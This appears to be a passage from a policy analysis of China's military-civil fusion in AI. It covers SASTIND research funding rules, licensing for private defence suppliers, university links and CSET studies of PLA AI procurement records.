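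Secrecy also limits what applicants can learn. Anyone can read the title of a Key Task, but the full list of its key technologies, performance targets and required results is not public. Civilian and private firms have to request it through official channels, usually the defence-industry office of their province. Applicants must meet every performance target on the list. The public text is therefore good evidence of SASTIND's interests, but it reveals little about the performance SASTIND wanted. It does not specify how many targets a system should recognize, at what distance, or with how many errors.

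SASTIND also asks applicants to coordinate with related civilian and military research plans, to link their work to existing defence projects and to use only one application channel. This is meant to avoid duplication, which is one of the general aims of fusion. Coordination is a reasonable requirement but hard to meet, because applicants cannot check their proposals against secret military projects. The guidelines contain no solution to this problem, so in practice the officials who forward and review proposals would have to notice any overlap.

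Those officials must also limit the number of applications and the total sum requested. For each Key Task, a managing department may put forward only one lead applicant. A private AI firm can therefore be eliminated before SASTIND sees its proposal if another organization applying through the same department has a better one.

### The rule on defence partners

A civilian or privately run organization that leads a project must choose a "defence-industry application unit" (军工应用单位) as a partner, meaning a defence-industry organization that would use the results. Potential users also qualify, so the partner does not need to already have a weapon that requires the technology. The rule probably covers ordinary universities too, because the Chinese word used for "civilian", 民口, refers to the civilian sector in general.

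Suppose a private company in Hangzhou makes software for spotting vehicles in traffic-camera video and wants to apply for the target-recognition topic. The company and its choices are invented, but the conditions are those of the 2018 guidelines.

1. The company reads the topic, which is 20 Chinese characters long. The topic is an Incubation Area, so the company can ask for 1–3 million yuan and must offer new methods. A polished version of its traffic software would miss the point.
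2. It appoints a project leader. Its chief scientist was once an associate professor and now works for the company full-time, so she qualifies if she is not running another defence basic research project.
3. It looks for a defence user and approaches an institute that designs drones for one of the defence conglomerates. The institute has no current order for the software but can see a use for it, which makes it a potential user.
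4. The institute takes the only free place. Incubation projects may involve at most two organizations, so the company cannot also bring in the university laboratory with which it usually works.
5. The partners divide the work and arrange to meet the secrecy rules. The company contributes its algorithms and the institute explains what a drone's camera sees and how much computing power fits on board. It may also supply images.
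6. The company submits the proposal through the provincial defence-industry office in Zhejiang. If it passes there, SASTIND has it reviewed and decides whether to fund it.
7. After two or three years, the company delivers its methods and test results. The institute has no duty to put them into a drone, and the PLA has no duty to buy one.

The largest possible grant, spread over three years and split equally, would give the company 500,000 yuan a year. That might support a small research team, but it would give a successful AI company little reason to take on secrecy rules and a new kind of customer.

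The partner inside the defence industry may be worth more than the money. It could help a traffic-software firm find out what a drone designer needs, which the firm has few ways to do alone, and obtain military images, which are scarce. Kania notes that machine learning often needs very large amounts of data and that PLA researchers themselves complain of a shortage of suitable operational data. The partner also gives SASTIND some assurance that the research has a use.

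However, the rule has a serious drawback for newcomers. A company must find a willing defence partner before it can lead a bid, which favours firms that already have contacts. The rule also gives an established defence institute power over potential competitors, because it could decline to cooperate or use the joint project to learn how to build the software itself. The guidelines do not settle who owns the results.

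SASTIND's rule makes civilian researchers turn towards defence users, but it does not require the defence side to seek civilian partners. A conglomerate that leads a project may work with a private company, or it can fill all the places with defence-industry institutes. Since fusion in AI aims largely to bring civilian technology into the military, requiring defence institutes to find a civilian partner would arguably have done more to achieve that aim.

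A private company can also avoid the rule by letting a defence institute lead and joining as the second organization. This is probably easier for a firm with no record in defence work, although the firm gives up control of the project. A Key Task is more flexible because three organizations may take part. For the firmware topic, a private security company could lead, with a defence user and a university laboratory as partners.

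The partner rule also applied outside AI and cutting-edge research. SASTIND used the same wording in a second call of June 2018, on manufacturing processes for weapons, so the rule seems to have been a standard condition for civilian applicants that year.

### How much money was on offer

The guidelines do not give a total budget. If SASTIND awarded exactly one grant for every topic, the sums would be:

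- 17 Key Tasks at 3–5 million yuan: 51–85 million yuan
- 24 Incubation Areas at 1–3 million yuan: 24–72 million yuan
- Total: 75–157 million yuan, or about $11–22 million at seven yuan to the dollar

This estimate leaves out the university discipline grants and the award-winning teams, whose number is unknown. It also assumes one grant per topic, which may be wrong. Each managing department can put forward only one lead applicant for a Key Task, but several departments could send rival proposals, and SASTIND could in principle fund more than one. Incubation Areas have no such limit. SASTIND may also have received no good proposal for some topics and paid nothing.

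On the same assumption, the five topics clearly about AI would receive 9–19 million yuan, or roughly $1.3–2.7 million. All 11 "intelligent" topics together would receive 19–41 million yuan. Alibaba's October 2017 pledge of $15 billion for research was thousands of times larger than either total.

Other Chinese calls for research from the same period give a better sense of scale. The civilian ones belong to the National Key Research and Development Plan. *“变革性技术关键科学问题”重点专项2017年度项目申报指南* (2017) calls for research on transformative technologies, and Kania cites it as a source of funding for deep learning and neural-network chips. *“制造基础技术与关键部件”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2018) covers bearings, sensors, precision instruments and other manufacturing basics.

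| Call | Projects | State money (million yuan) | Average per project (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASTIND, cutting-edge technology, 2018 | 41, at one per topic | 75–157 (estimate) | 1.8–3.8 |
| SASTIND, weapons manufacturing, 2018 | 68, at one per topic | 138–274 (estimate) | 2.0–4.0 |
| Civilian, transformative technologies, 2017 | 13, at one per topic | About 390 | About 30 |
| Civilian, manufacturing basics, 2018 | At least 43 | About 600 | At most about 14 |

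The civilian projects are much larger, partly because they are organized differently. A project on transformative technologies could include up to ten organizations, which would receive an average of 3 million yuan each. If three organizations shared the largest SASTIND grant, they would receive about 1.7 million yuan each, so the gap per organization is less than twofold. The civilian call still had several times as much money in total, for fewer topics.

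SASTIND's grants look fairly normal compared with those of another programme for defence-relevant research. China's natural science foundation, 国家自然科学基金委员会 (2018), ran a joint fund with the state aerospace group CASC for research on manufacturing spacecraft and rockets. Over four years, it offered an average of about 8 million yuan in direct costs for large projects and 2.25 million for smaller ones, or about 2 million and 560,000 yuan a year. A SASTIND Key Task paid between 1 million and 2.5 million yuan a year, depending on the grant and the length of the project.

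SASTIND's weapons-manufacturing call was nearly twice as large as its call on cutting-edge technology. The manufacturing call's subjects include casting magnesium parts, welding armour and assembling missile sections. In it, SASTIND explained that designers had had to lower their specifications because manufacturing processes could not handle new materials and structures. It also required applicants for the larger grants to provide at least 30% of the total funding themselves. AI appears in only a few items, such as machine vision for assembling optical guidance systems and "intelligent" welding of titanium panels. In mid-2018, SASTIND apparently planned to spend more on building existing kinds of weapons properly than on all new technology, including AI.

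These sums suggest that the cutting-edge call served more to show researchers which problems the defence industry cared about than to buy military AI. A few million yuan can pay for a doctoral student or a test rig, but not for a system that an army could use. Successful researchers also got an official project and, if they were civilians, a partner in the defence industry. For a university group hoping for larger defence contracts later, that could matter more than the grant.

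The sums are weak evidence of China's total spending on military AI. Early research on methods is cheap in any country, and the expensive work of collecting data, building prototypes and testing them in the field comes later. Kania names the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department and the equipment departments of the armed services as separate sources of money for AI projects. She considers the total difficult to estimate credibly.

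## How civilian firms and universities enter defence work

A SASTIND grant can bring a civilian company into defence research, but a company that wants to sell to the PLA must also obtain permits. Universities have an easier route, because the ones most involved in military work have had close ties to the arms industry for decades. The evidence on both groups, mainly rules and studies of institutions, is fairly good on how each channel should work but much weaker on how much technology passes through it.

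### Opening the market to private firms

The government began letting private firms compete for some weapons licences in 2005 but published no detailed procedure. Two years later COSTIND, the commission that SASTIND replaced in 2008, tried to provide one. Its *Guiding Opinions on the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector* (2007) argues, largely on economic grounds, that private firms would increase competition and bring new technology into weapons development. That July, COSTIND published a guide to the necessary permits in its *Notice on the Publication of the Guide to the Participation* (2007).

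Jiang (2007), in *China opens military industry to private businesses*, reported the terms on which private firms could enter defence work. A firm needed a permit to work on any weapon in a special catalogue. To manufacture weapons, it also had to meet secrecy standards and hold certificates for quality and safe production. Qualifying firms could bid for projects, invest in them alongside military enterprises, take part in restructuring arms makers and apply for tax exemptions. Zhang Huipeng, a COSTIND official, told Jiang that the earlier regulation had been unclear to both applicants and those implementing it. Zhang declined to disclose how many private firms held licences.

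*Share reform extended to key weapon producers* (Shangguan, 2007) reports that companies making strategic weapons or holding major state secrets had to remain wholly state-owned.

In 2012 SASTIND promised private investors the same treatment as state arms makers in market entry, competition for work and taxes. However, its *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital* (2012) suggests open tenders mainly for low-risk purchases, such as projects that do not directly involve military secrets, need only modest investment or already have many qualified suppliers. This description would cover ordinary office software but not a system for choosing targets.

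The 2012 policy also covers only domestic capital, as SASTIND excluded investment from foreign countries, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. This is awkward for AI because several of China's largest technology companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, have foreign shareholders. The clause does not forbid the PLA to buy from these companies, but the policy does not encourage their foreign investors to participate.

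### The four permits

A supplier may need up to four approvals, depending on what it sells and how secret the work is:

| Permit | What the supplier has to show | How officials later eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy qualification | It can protect classified information | Some registered suppliers may sign a secrecy agreement with the customer instead |
| Quality-system certificate | Its quality controls suit military work | Some registered suppliers may use a different quality certificate |
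| Research and production licence | It is fit to develop or make an item in the licensing catalogue | The catalogue shrank to 285 items |
| Contractor qualification | It is fit to supply equipment to the PLA | A trial offers simpler registration to mainly civilian firms |

Chinese officials themselves thought the system worked badly. The *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises* (2014), translated by CSET, lists poorly connected reviews, cumbersome procedures, long approval times and high thresholds for entry. Officials planned to cut duplicate reviews by the end of 2014 and wanted significantly more private firms in weapons work by the end of 2015.

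The licensing catalogue then became much shorter. Shanghai Daily's *China relaxes restrictions on weaponry research, production* reported an edition with 755 items, a third as many as the 2005 list. By the end of 2018 only 285 remained, down from 4,900 in 2000, according to the Chinese brokerage Huachuang Securities. These counts exaggerate the change somewhat, because an item can be anything from a complete weapon to a component.

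The 2018 cuts probably helped AI firms more than earlier cuts did. Huachuang Securities noted that regulators removed most items at the level of equipment and components, including electronic components and general military electronics. Few AI companies build whole weapons, so many of their products would now fall outside the catalogue. However, a firm that no longer needs a licence may still need the other three approvals.

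Document requirements have also become lighter, at least for some suppliers. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau publishes a list of documents, and a registered supplier must show inspectors any that have changed since it registered. A secrecy agreement with the customer can replace a secrecy certificate, and the supplier may offer any quality certificate that it believes proves its system is adequate. It also has to provide a financial audit and its main customers' opinions of how it has performed its contracts. A new firm could find it difficult to provide those opinions.

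In *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors*, Grevatt reports another trial in which the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department simplified registration for companies that work primarily in civilian technology. The trial dates from the 2021–25 plan period, and the department expected to extend it if it succeeded. In July 2023 the same department issued a military standard that combines supervision of a contractor's quality system and its qualification, which could replace two inspections with one.

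The trend since then is less clear. Xi signed revised regulations on military equipment research, which took effect on 1 March 2025. They cover quality, costs, acceptance of finished work and confidentiality. Army Technology expected tighter controls, but the defence ministry published few details, so the new rules could have made entry easier or harder.

The imaginary Hangzhou company that makes traffic-camera software would probably need no production licence to sell a version to an army unit. The PLA would have to accept it as a contractor, and it would need secrecy clearance, or a lighter substitute, before the unit could show it classified drone footage. It could sell to a logistics firm without either step.

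The demands are far greater at the top of the system. The Japanese export-control centre CISTEC gives three examples of contractors with the highest secrecy qualification: the manufacturer of the DF-4 intercontinental missile, an institute that develops inertial navigation, and an institute for protection against electromagnetic effects. All three belong to state conglomerates and hold all four permits. A start-up would have little in common with any of them, although they are only examples and not a full count of such contractors.

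### How buyers and sellers find each other

Private firms with the right permits still need a way to learn what the PLA wants and to show it what they can make. Officials have built two main tools for this: the military's procurement website and a catalogue of civilian products that the industry ministry recommends to the armed forces.

In 2018 the industry ministry and SASTIND asked local officials to collect products for the catalogue from civilian companies, institutes and universities. The fields included target recognition, image processing, cloud computing and "intelligent" uncrewed equipment. Each locality could generally submit up to 40 entries per field, and entries could not contain state secrets. The ministry could then pass suitable entries to military and defence-industry buyers.

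This procedure helps buyers find companies they have never heard of, but a company must describe its product without knowing the secret requirement the product might meet. The first person to decide whether to forward an entry may also be a local official with no military experience.

Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, cites a brokerage report that counted 143 listed companies from the civilian sector doing defence work in 2024, up from 25 in 2014. The number of companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges roughly doubled over that decade, which explains only part of the increase. The count covers all defence work and excludes unlisted firms, which include many AI start-ups. Xinmin Weekly also reports that private companies used to supply mainly ordinary parts but are moving towards complete systems, with a few leading whole projects.

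### Universities and research institutes

Universities supply the military side with graduates, research and sometimes finished prototypes. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which include Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Singh's *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India* (2026) treats these universities and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as central to the PLA's work on AI.

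Graduate employment figures support this for the universities. Singh cites a CSET study in which about 6,000 graduates joined state-owned defence enterprises. Graduates of six of the Seven Sons made up 16% of the employed graduates in the data but about 72% of those who joined major defence companies. They were therefore more than 13 times as likely to join such a company as the other employed graduates.

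The same figures also show how narrow this route is. If fusion had drawn widely on China's universities, more of the recruits would presumably have come from elsewhere. But the figures cover all disciplines, so they don't show how many AI specialists the defence companies hired, or how many good ones went to internet companies instead.

Universities pass research to the military through contracts and joint laboratories. Singh reports that the Seven Sons received more than 100 AI-related defence contracts in 2023 and 2024. One contractor, Harbin Engineering University, worked on models that let a swarm of underwater drones reorganize its mission. Nanjing University of Science and Technology developed simulation controllers for dexterous robots. Northwestern Polytechnical University has a national engineering centre for drones that supports research on autonomous flight, swarms and cooperation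 between people and machines.

In a joint laboratory, the military partner can bring a practical problem, money and data it would not release to an outsider, while the university brings researchers and methods. According to Singh, SASTIND called for more defence laboratories and innovation centres of this kind in 2016 and wanted technology firms to join them. In its 2018 call on cutting-edge technology, SASTIND gave special weight to defence innovation bases, so a university that already had one had a better chance of getting the next grant.

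Secrecy is probably the main drawback for the researchers. A scientist who can't publish results or discuss them with foreign colleagues gives up much of what builds an academic career. This should matter less at universities that have long done defence work, where staff know the conditions when they take the job.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has over 100 research institutes. According to Singh, it had more than 90 AI-related contracts with the PLA over the same two years, worth about $20 million in total. The average of roughly $220,000 per contract suggests research studies and small systems more than large weapons programmes. The academy's Shenyang Institute of Automation has worked on underwater vehicles and swarms, and an institute in Changchun develops optics for missile guidance and surveillance.

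Singh concludes that fusion lets advances in AI move more quickly from academic laboratories into military use. The contracts are good evidence that these institutions work for the PLA, but much weaker evidence that fusion speeds this transfer, because they do not record whether a system reached a unit or how long that took. Many of the institutions also have a long history of defence research, so some of this work might have happened without the policy.

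The PLA has also built its own AI institutes. In 2019, Kania described several of them to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. They included centres for AI and for unmanned systems at the Academy of Military Science's then new defence technology institute. Her testimony describes the centres' first years and is not evidence of their present size or work. A military institute can adapt a published civilian method without a company's help, but it has to compete with private companies for engineers.

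Some people personally connect the military with civilian researchers. Ding gives the example of Li Deyi, a PLA major general who also headed the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a civilian learned society. Someone in that position knows which civilian researchers are good and what the military lacks, and can introduce the researchers to the military without a formal programme. It is hard to measure how much technology moves this way, because the fact that someone holds both posts does not show how often they pass on knowledge.

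### Investment funds and fusion zones

Xinmin Weekly reports that China has dozens of national demonstration zones for military-civil fusion. In zones such as those in Chengdu and Xi'an, local governments have set up special funds and industrial parks to attract firms to defence work, offering private defence firms laboratory space, shared equipment and training. A small company could use this help to pay for testing equipment or secure premises before it has any military income.

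A fusion zone can bring a start-up close to a potential customer, but it cannot buy on the PLA's behalf. Local officials also support firms for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue, so a company may move to a zone for the cheap laboratory and still sell mostly to civilians. The number of zones is therefore a poor measure of how much technology reaches the military.

Private money can also go into the defence industry. In 2012 SASTIND set no limit on the private share of projects in its unclassified catalogue of fields for "social investment". According to CSET's translator, that term covers any funding from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and banks. A report of "social capital" going into defence may therefore describe investment by state-owned bodies.

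### Whether firms have to cooperate

A Chinese company could give its AI to the military because of legal duty, political pressure or commercial incentive, and the evidence for each is different. The common claim abroad that companies must hand over their AI on demand combines all three.

The usual legal basis is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, which under the law include military intelligence bodies, request this help. These articles would easily cover a request for a company's data on a foreign official, but an order to develop drone software for the army would be much harder to justify under them because designing weapons is not intelligence work.

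The National Defence Law and the National Defence Mobilization Law cover requisition. Under the mobilization law, once the state has ordered mobilization and its reserves fall short, governments can requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. Organizations must accept this, and the state must return the property or pay compensation. A data centre clearly falls within the definition, but it is less certain that a trained AI model does. In peacetime, these powers give the PLA no general right to a company's software.

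The rules on weapons work give firms more choice. SASTIND wrote in 2012 that private firms "can" undertake weapons research and must apply for the relevant permits. Most of the duties begin after a firm agrees to take on a task, when it must accept supervision, protect secrets and complete the work. Officials can hold it to account for violations.

The best case for compulsion rests on the Party's power rather than on any single article of law. Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, describes a Party with unchallenged authority over all social institutions. No company could count on a court to protect it from such a Party by reading a law narrowly. The Party has also sought more influence inside private companies. CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* describes a speech in which Ye Qing, a vice chairman of China's main business federation, said he wanted internal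 Party groups to control personnel decisions and audit their companies.

If Party groups had that power, a manager who refused military work could lose a promotion without anyone mentioning the law. CSIS thinks the overall aim is to make a wide range of businesses willing to help with national strategic goals. But Ye was making a proposal, and the speech is not evidence that Party groups already had these powers or had used them to obtain AI for the PLA.

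The government has spent two decades trying to attract private firms. It has offered tax exemptions, shortened the licensing catalogue, paid for laboratories and asked local officials to look for suitable products. Much of this would be unnecessary if officials could order any company to deliver what the PLA needed. Cheung estimated that very few commercial high-tech firms had done defence work, which also suggests that most could stay away, though many may never have had anything the PLA wanted.

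A company can quietly decline defence work by never applying for permits or answering tenders. If officials press it to cooperate, it can assign a weak team or offer an old product. This limits what compulsion can achieve in AI, because a buyer often needs the developer to adapt a system to new data and repair it when it fails, and seizing a copy of the software would not provide that help.

Firms can probably avoid routine defence work in most cases, because both the rules and the incentives are based on voluntary participation. A direct request from the security services or the top leadership would be much harder to refuse, whatever the law allowed. There is little public evidence on this point, since neither the firm nor the state has much reason to publicize a refusal. The PLA also has no need to compel the developer of an open-weight model, because it can download the parameters without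 asking.

### Barriers that Chinese sources describe

Chinese officials and researchers have been fairly open about the advantages state firms have over private ones. The 2014 opinions describe attracting private companies as a way to break "industry monopolies". Ma (2016), writing for the State Council's Development Research Center, called for stronger antimonopoly review and for reforms to open the arms groups' non-core business and supporting production to outside specialists. These recommendations suggest that private firms did not yet compete on equal terms.

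Xinmin Weekly is more favourable, saying that common standards for tenders, quality and acceptance ensure fair competition. Common standards do remove one kind of discrimination, but a private firm still depends on conglomerates that may be both its customers and its competitors. CNAS (2021) judged that state-owned enterprises dominated the defence sector and remained "walled off" from the commercial economy. The number of listed suppliers has since grown, which suggests that entry has become easier but does not show how much business the newcomers get.

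Ownership of inventions is another problem. In 2012 SASTIND required applicants for government dual-use projects involving defence intellectual property to get approval from both SASTIND and the PLA's equipment department. A firm that wanted to reuse such an invention in a commercial product therefore needed two more approvals.

In July 2025, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology invited bids to upgrade its cloud platform and its system for recruiting and training graduate students, which includes ordinary functions such as course registration. Under the contract terms, the university would own all source code, documents and related intellectual property. The software had to run on Chinese-made hardware and software, and the supplier would see the detailed development standards only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

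Customers often own the software they commission, so the ownership clause is not unique to the PLA. It would still deter many AI companies, because they make their money by selling the same code to many customers. A company could try to keep its main product separate and transfer only the code it wrote for the university. But the tender also requires the supplier to respond to every change in the data requirements during the project, and the more custom code this takes, the more the supplier has to transfer.

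## What procurement records show about AI bought for the military

The defence university's 2025 tender is one of thousands of procurement records that Chinese military buyers publish every year. A request for proposals describes what the buyer wants, while an award notice gives the winner and often the price. Both are closer to the PLA's actual use of AI than a national plan or a permit rule, because a buyer intends to spend money on a particular product.

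CSET has published three studies of the Chinese military's AI procurement records. The first two found that most suppliers were private firms. In the larger of the two, though, state-owned companies received more than twice as much money as private ones. Writers can therefore cite the same dataset as evidence that fusion is working or that the established defence industry still dominates.

### The 2020 baseline

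For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 procurement records from between 30 March and 1 December 2020, including 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. They read these and dropped 180 that had no clear connection with AI, including automatic drilling equipment and contracts for military education, which the keyword "learning" had brought in. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9% of the public awards.

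Their definition of AI was still broad. It included ordinary off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution.

The 343 contracts went to at least 273 suppliers, of which 166 (61%) were private companies. About a quarter of the suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and 9% were universities. Fedasiuk and colleagues write at one point that private companies won 61% of the contracts, but that figure must be a share of suppliers, since 166 is 61% of 273. About two-thirds of the private companies were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees.

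The contracts were small. The 205 with available prices averaged about $240,000 and totalled $49 million. Drones and other autonomous vehicles accounted for 35% of the contracts, intelligence and surveillance for 18%, and maintenance and logistics for 11%. Only 4% concerned automatic target recognition. These categories are rough. When an AI assistant sorted the same contracts, its labels matched the researchers' half the time at first and 62% of the time after the researchers revised some of their labels.

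The study's best-known estimate is that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues calculated this as 1.9% of an equipment budget of roughly $86 billion. They call it a minimum because their data omit secret projects and most research. But 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, so applying it to the budget assumes that an AI contract costs as much as the average equipment contract. If AI contracts cost less than average, which seems likely in a budget that also pays for ships and aircraft, spending on AI equipment could be well below $1.6 billion.

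The buyers in this dataset were often not military units. The space and missile conglomerate CASC and its subsidiaries placed 82 of the 343 AI contracts, more than any branch of the PLA. When a private company sold sensors to a CASC institute, the researchers counted the sale as a PLA contract. The sale is arguably good evidence of fusion, because the conglomerate bought from an outside company, but the PLA may never have used the sensors.

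### Who won contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They used a long list of Chinese keywords to find candidate notices, then classified each one by the words in its title and, separately, by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini language model whether the purchase fitted their definition. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

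The definition covers AI software, hardware that may contain or support AI, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. The title keywords include "software", "server" and "data", so some ordinary information technology has probably passed both tests. This would tend to raise the share of private firms, since many of them sell software and servers.

In total, 3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won at least once. McFaul and colleagues looked up the ownership only of the 338 that won two or more contracts, and sorted them into three groups:

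| Type of repeat winner | Organizations | Awards | Known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | About 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,000 |

The number of awards to state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on their average contract value and the proportion of their notices without a price. The percentages are shares of the repeat winners' totals.

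Nontraditional vendors, which are roughly the private firms, account for almost three-quarters of the organizations, half of the awards and a quarter of the money. News reports usually quote the share of organizations, which is the figure that depends most on how the researchers counted. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent wherever the subsidiary disclosed one, so the electronics conglomerate CETC appears as one organization even though it has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. This method is sensible for measuring CETC's importance, but it makes the state sector look small in a count of organizations.

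The number of vendors is a poor guide to where the money went. The conglomerates' own research institutes won 121 awards worth $132.9 million, more than the combined value of awards to all 243 nontraditional vendors.

### How concentrated the awards were

The PLA's 2,857 public AI awards went to 1,560 winners, an average of 1.8 each, so no small group of companies took all of this business.

The average says much less about how evenly the awards were spread. Suppose that one company wins ten contracts and nine others win one each. The average is 1.9, although a single company has more than half of the business. The actual figures also combine a long tail with a fairly compact top:

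- 1,222 organizations, or 78% of the winners, won exactly once.
- The 338 repeat winners averaged nearly five awards each.
- The top 25 won 23% of all contracts, or about 26 each.

The average also doesn't account for contract size. A $5.1 million contract that one CETC institute won for a big-data information system counts the same as a small university study. And a market with many winners overall can still have only one plausible supplier of a particular product, such as software for analysing sonar.

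This average is also not comparable with the 2020 data, which work out at 1.2 awards per supplier. The later study covers 24 months instead of eight, which gave firms more time to win again, and it merges subsidiaries with their parents. Either difference would raise the average even if the market had not changed. For similar reasons, the rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 does not measure growth.

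The later dataset contains a better measure of growth. McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although they give it as 16%. The known value rose by 12.5%, so the PLA was buying more AI, but in slightly smaller purchases.

### The leading winners and the new firms

Eleven of the top 15 contract winners were defence companies or research institutions with long-standing military ties. CETC won 90 contracts from 155 recorded bids, and CASC and the ordnance group Norinco came next among the state-owned companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33. Singh reports totals for the academy and the Seven Sons that closely match this dataset, so they are probably not independent confirmation.

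iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win as many as 20 contracts. Its projects included a system for processing and translating speech. PIESAT, which sells satellite-image analysis and combat simulation, and the drone maker JOUAV were also near the top of the group.

The nontraditional vendors are mostly small and young. Two-thirds date from after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Xi made fusion a national strategy and set up the Party commission to run it. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies in general, so the timing doesn't show that the policy created these firms, and McFaul and colleagues point out that their data offer little insight into why anyone founded them. At least 200 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest.

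The winners' locations suggest that closeness to the customer matters as well as skill in AI. Of the 331 repeat winners (those with at least two contracts) whose headquarters the researchers could locate, 97 were in Beijing, where many conglomerates, universities and technology companies are based. Sichuan and Shaanxi, two traditional centres of the arms industry, had 50 between them. Zhejiang had only five, although it has become one of China's main centres for AI.

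Some universities outside the defence system also won contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 15 and Tsinghua with seven. ASPI, an Australian think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work will help the military, and it rated 14 of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts "medium" or "low". East China Normal University, rated "low", won five, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings. This is perhaps the clearest sign in the data that military work has spread beyond its usual institutions, because it is hard to explain by long-standing ties to the military.

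McFaul and colleagues report that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid on, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state-owned enterprises (63%). They argue that this challenges the idea that state companies face little competition.

I would not put much weight on this comparison in an argument about fairness, because it covers only organizations that had won at least twice and so leaves out about 2,000 bidders that never won.

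Award notices list at most three bidders, so they omit many losing bids. Private and state companies may also seldom bid for the same work. A small software firm's win over similar firms does not show that it could beat CETC.

### What counts as a nontraditional vendor

McFaul and colleagues count a company as a nontraditional vendor if it does not report that a state-owned enterprise or research institution owns or oversees it. They checked company websites and supplemented them with business registration data. The term ordinarily means a newcomer from outside the defence establishment, but their definition does not consider how long a firm has sold to the PLA, so it would include a private company that has depended on military contracts for 20 years.

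The test also depends on what companies choose to disclose. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the beneficiaries of the new ownership. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The drone company Sichuan Tengden is another nontraditional vendor, but its founder came from a design institute of the aircraft conglomerate AVIC, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it.

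McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The true number of independent companies is probably lower than 243, because state-linked firms may not mention the link and private firms have little reason to claim state ownership.

A firm with a provincial government among its investors can still offer the PLA technology that the conglomerates lack. Such government investment therefore matters less for fusion than for the claim that the PLA has opened its market to outsiders.

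### What the PLA asked for

Award notices contain little about the product beyond its title. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, turned to the requests instead. They used the same search method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Their study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The PLA wanted AI for:

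- Decisions: combining news, maps and sensor data, predicting unrest or political tension, and suggesting how to allocate forces.
- Targeting: finding, identifying and tracking objects on land, at sea and in space, with a few requests for assessing damage after a strike.
- Sensing at sea: picking out submarines in sonar data, and learning what normal shipping and ocean noise look like so that anomalies stand out.
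- Influence: analysing public opinion, and producing and detecting deepfakes.
- Security: recognizing faces, gaits and vehicles around military bases, and monitoring phones and online accounts.
- Networks: detecting intruders, and jamming enemy communications or resisting jamming.

The AI-related requests vary widely. One buyer wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Another asked for a searchable library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages that an operator could use to assemble fake footage. A third wanted equipment to protect a base, including over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and some 130 pairs of translation glasses. The third request is mostly a large order for commercial goods, but it counts as one AI-related request like the others.

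Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because many involve several tasks and others are too vague to classify. Instead, they report areas where they noticed many requests, such as maritime surveillance. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) may refer to any object that a sensor detects, so some requests that look like preparation for an attack on satellites may only concern tracking them.

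The study largely leaves robots and uncrewed vehicles for later work, but the same three researchers include them in a Foreign Affairs article. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the researchers found the PLA testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets.

Many of the requests set deadlines of only three to six months after the contract is signed. Few suppliers could invent a new kind of system in that time, so the PLA presumably expected them to adapt existing products. Budgets were mostly small, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many were experiments or trial purchases, in which the PLA could tolerate some failures.

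Private suppliers may find the process slow. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news observatory, summarizes an August 2026 South China Morning Post report in which an unnamed employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained of long procurement cycles and strict cost control. Both accounts can be right, because the deadlines in the requests run from signature, while a company also has to get through the steps before that and wait for the next order afterwards. Six months of paid work also does not finance years of research.

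Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, in addition to meeting the entry rules for suppliers. This excludes the newest firms, which in AI may be the best ones. The military can still get their technology through an older company that installs their models, and some requests name particular commercial models.

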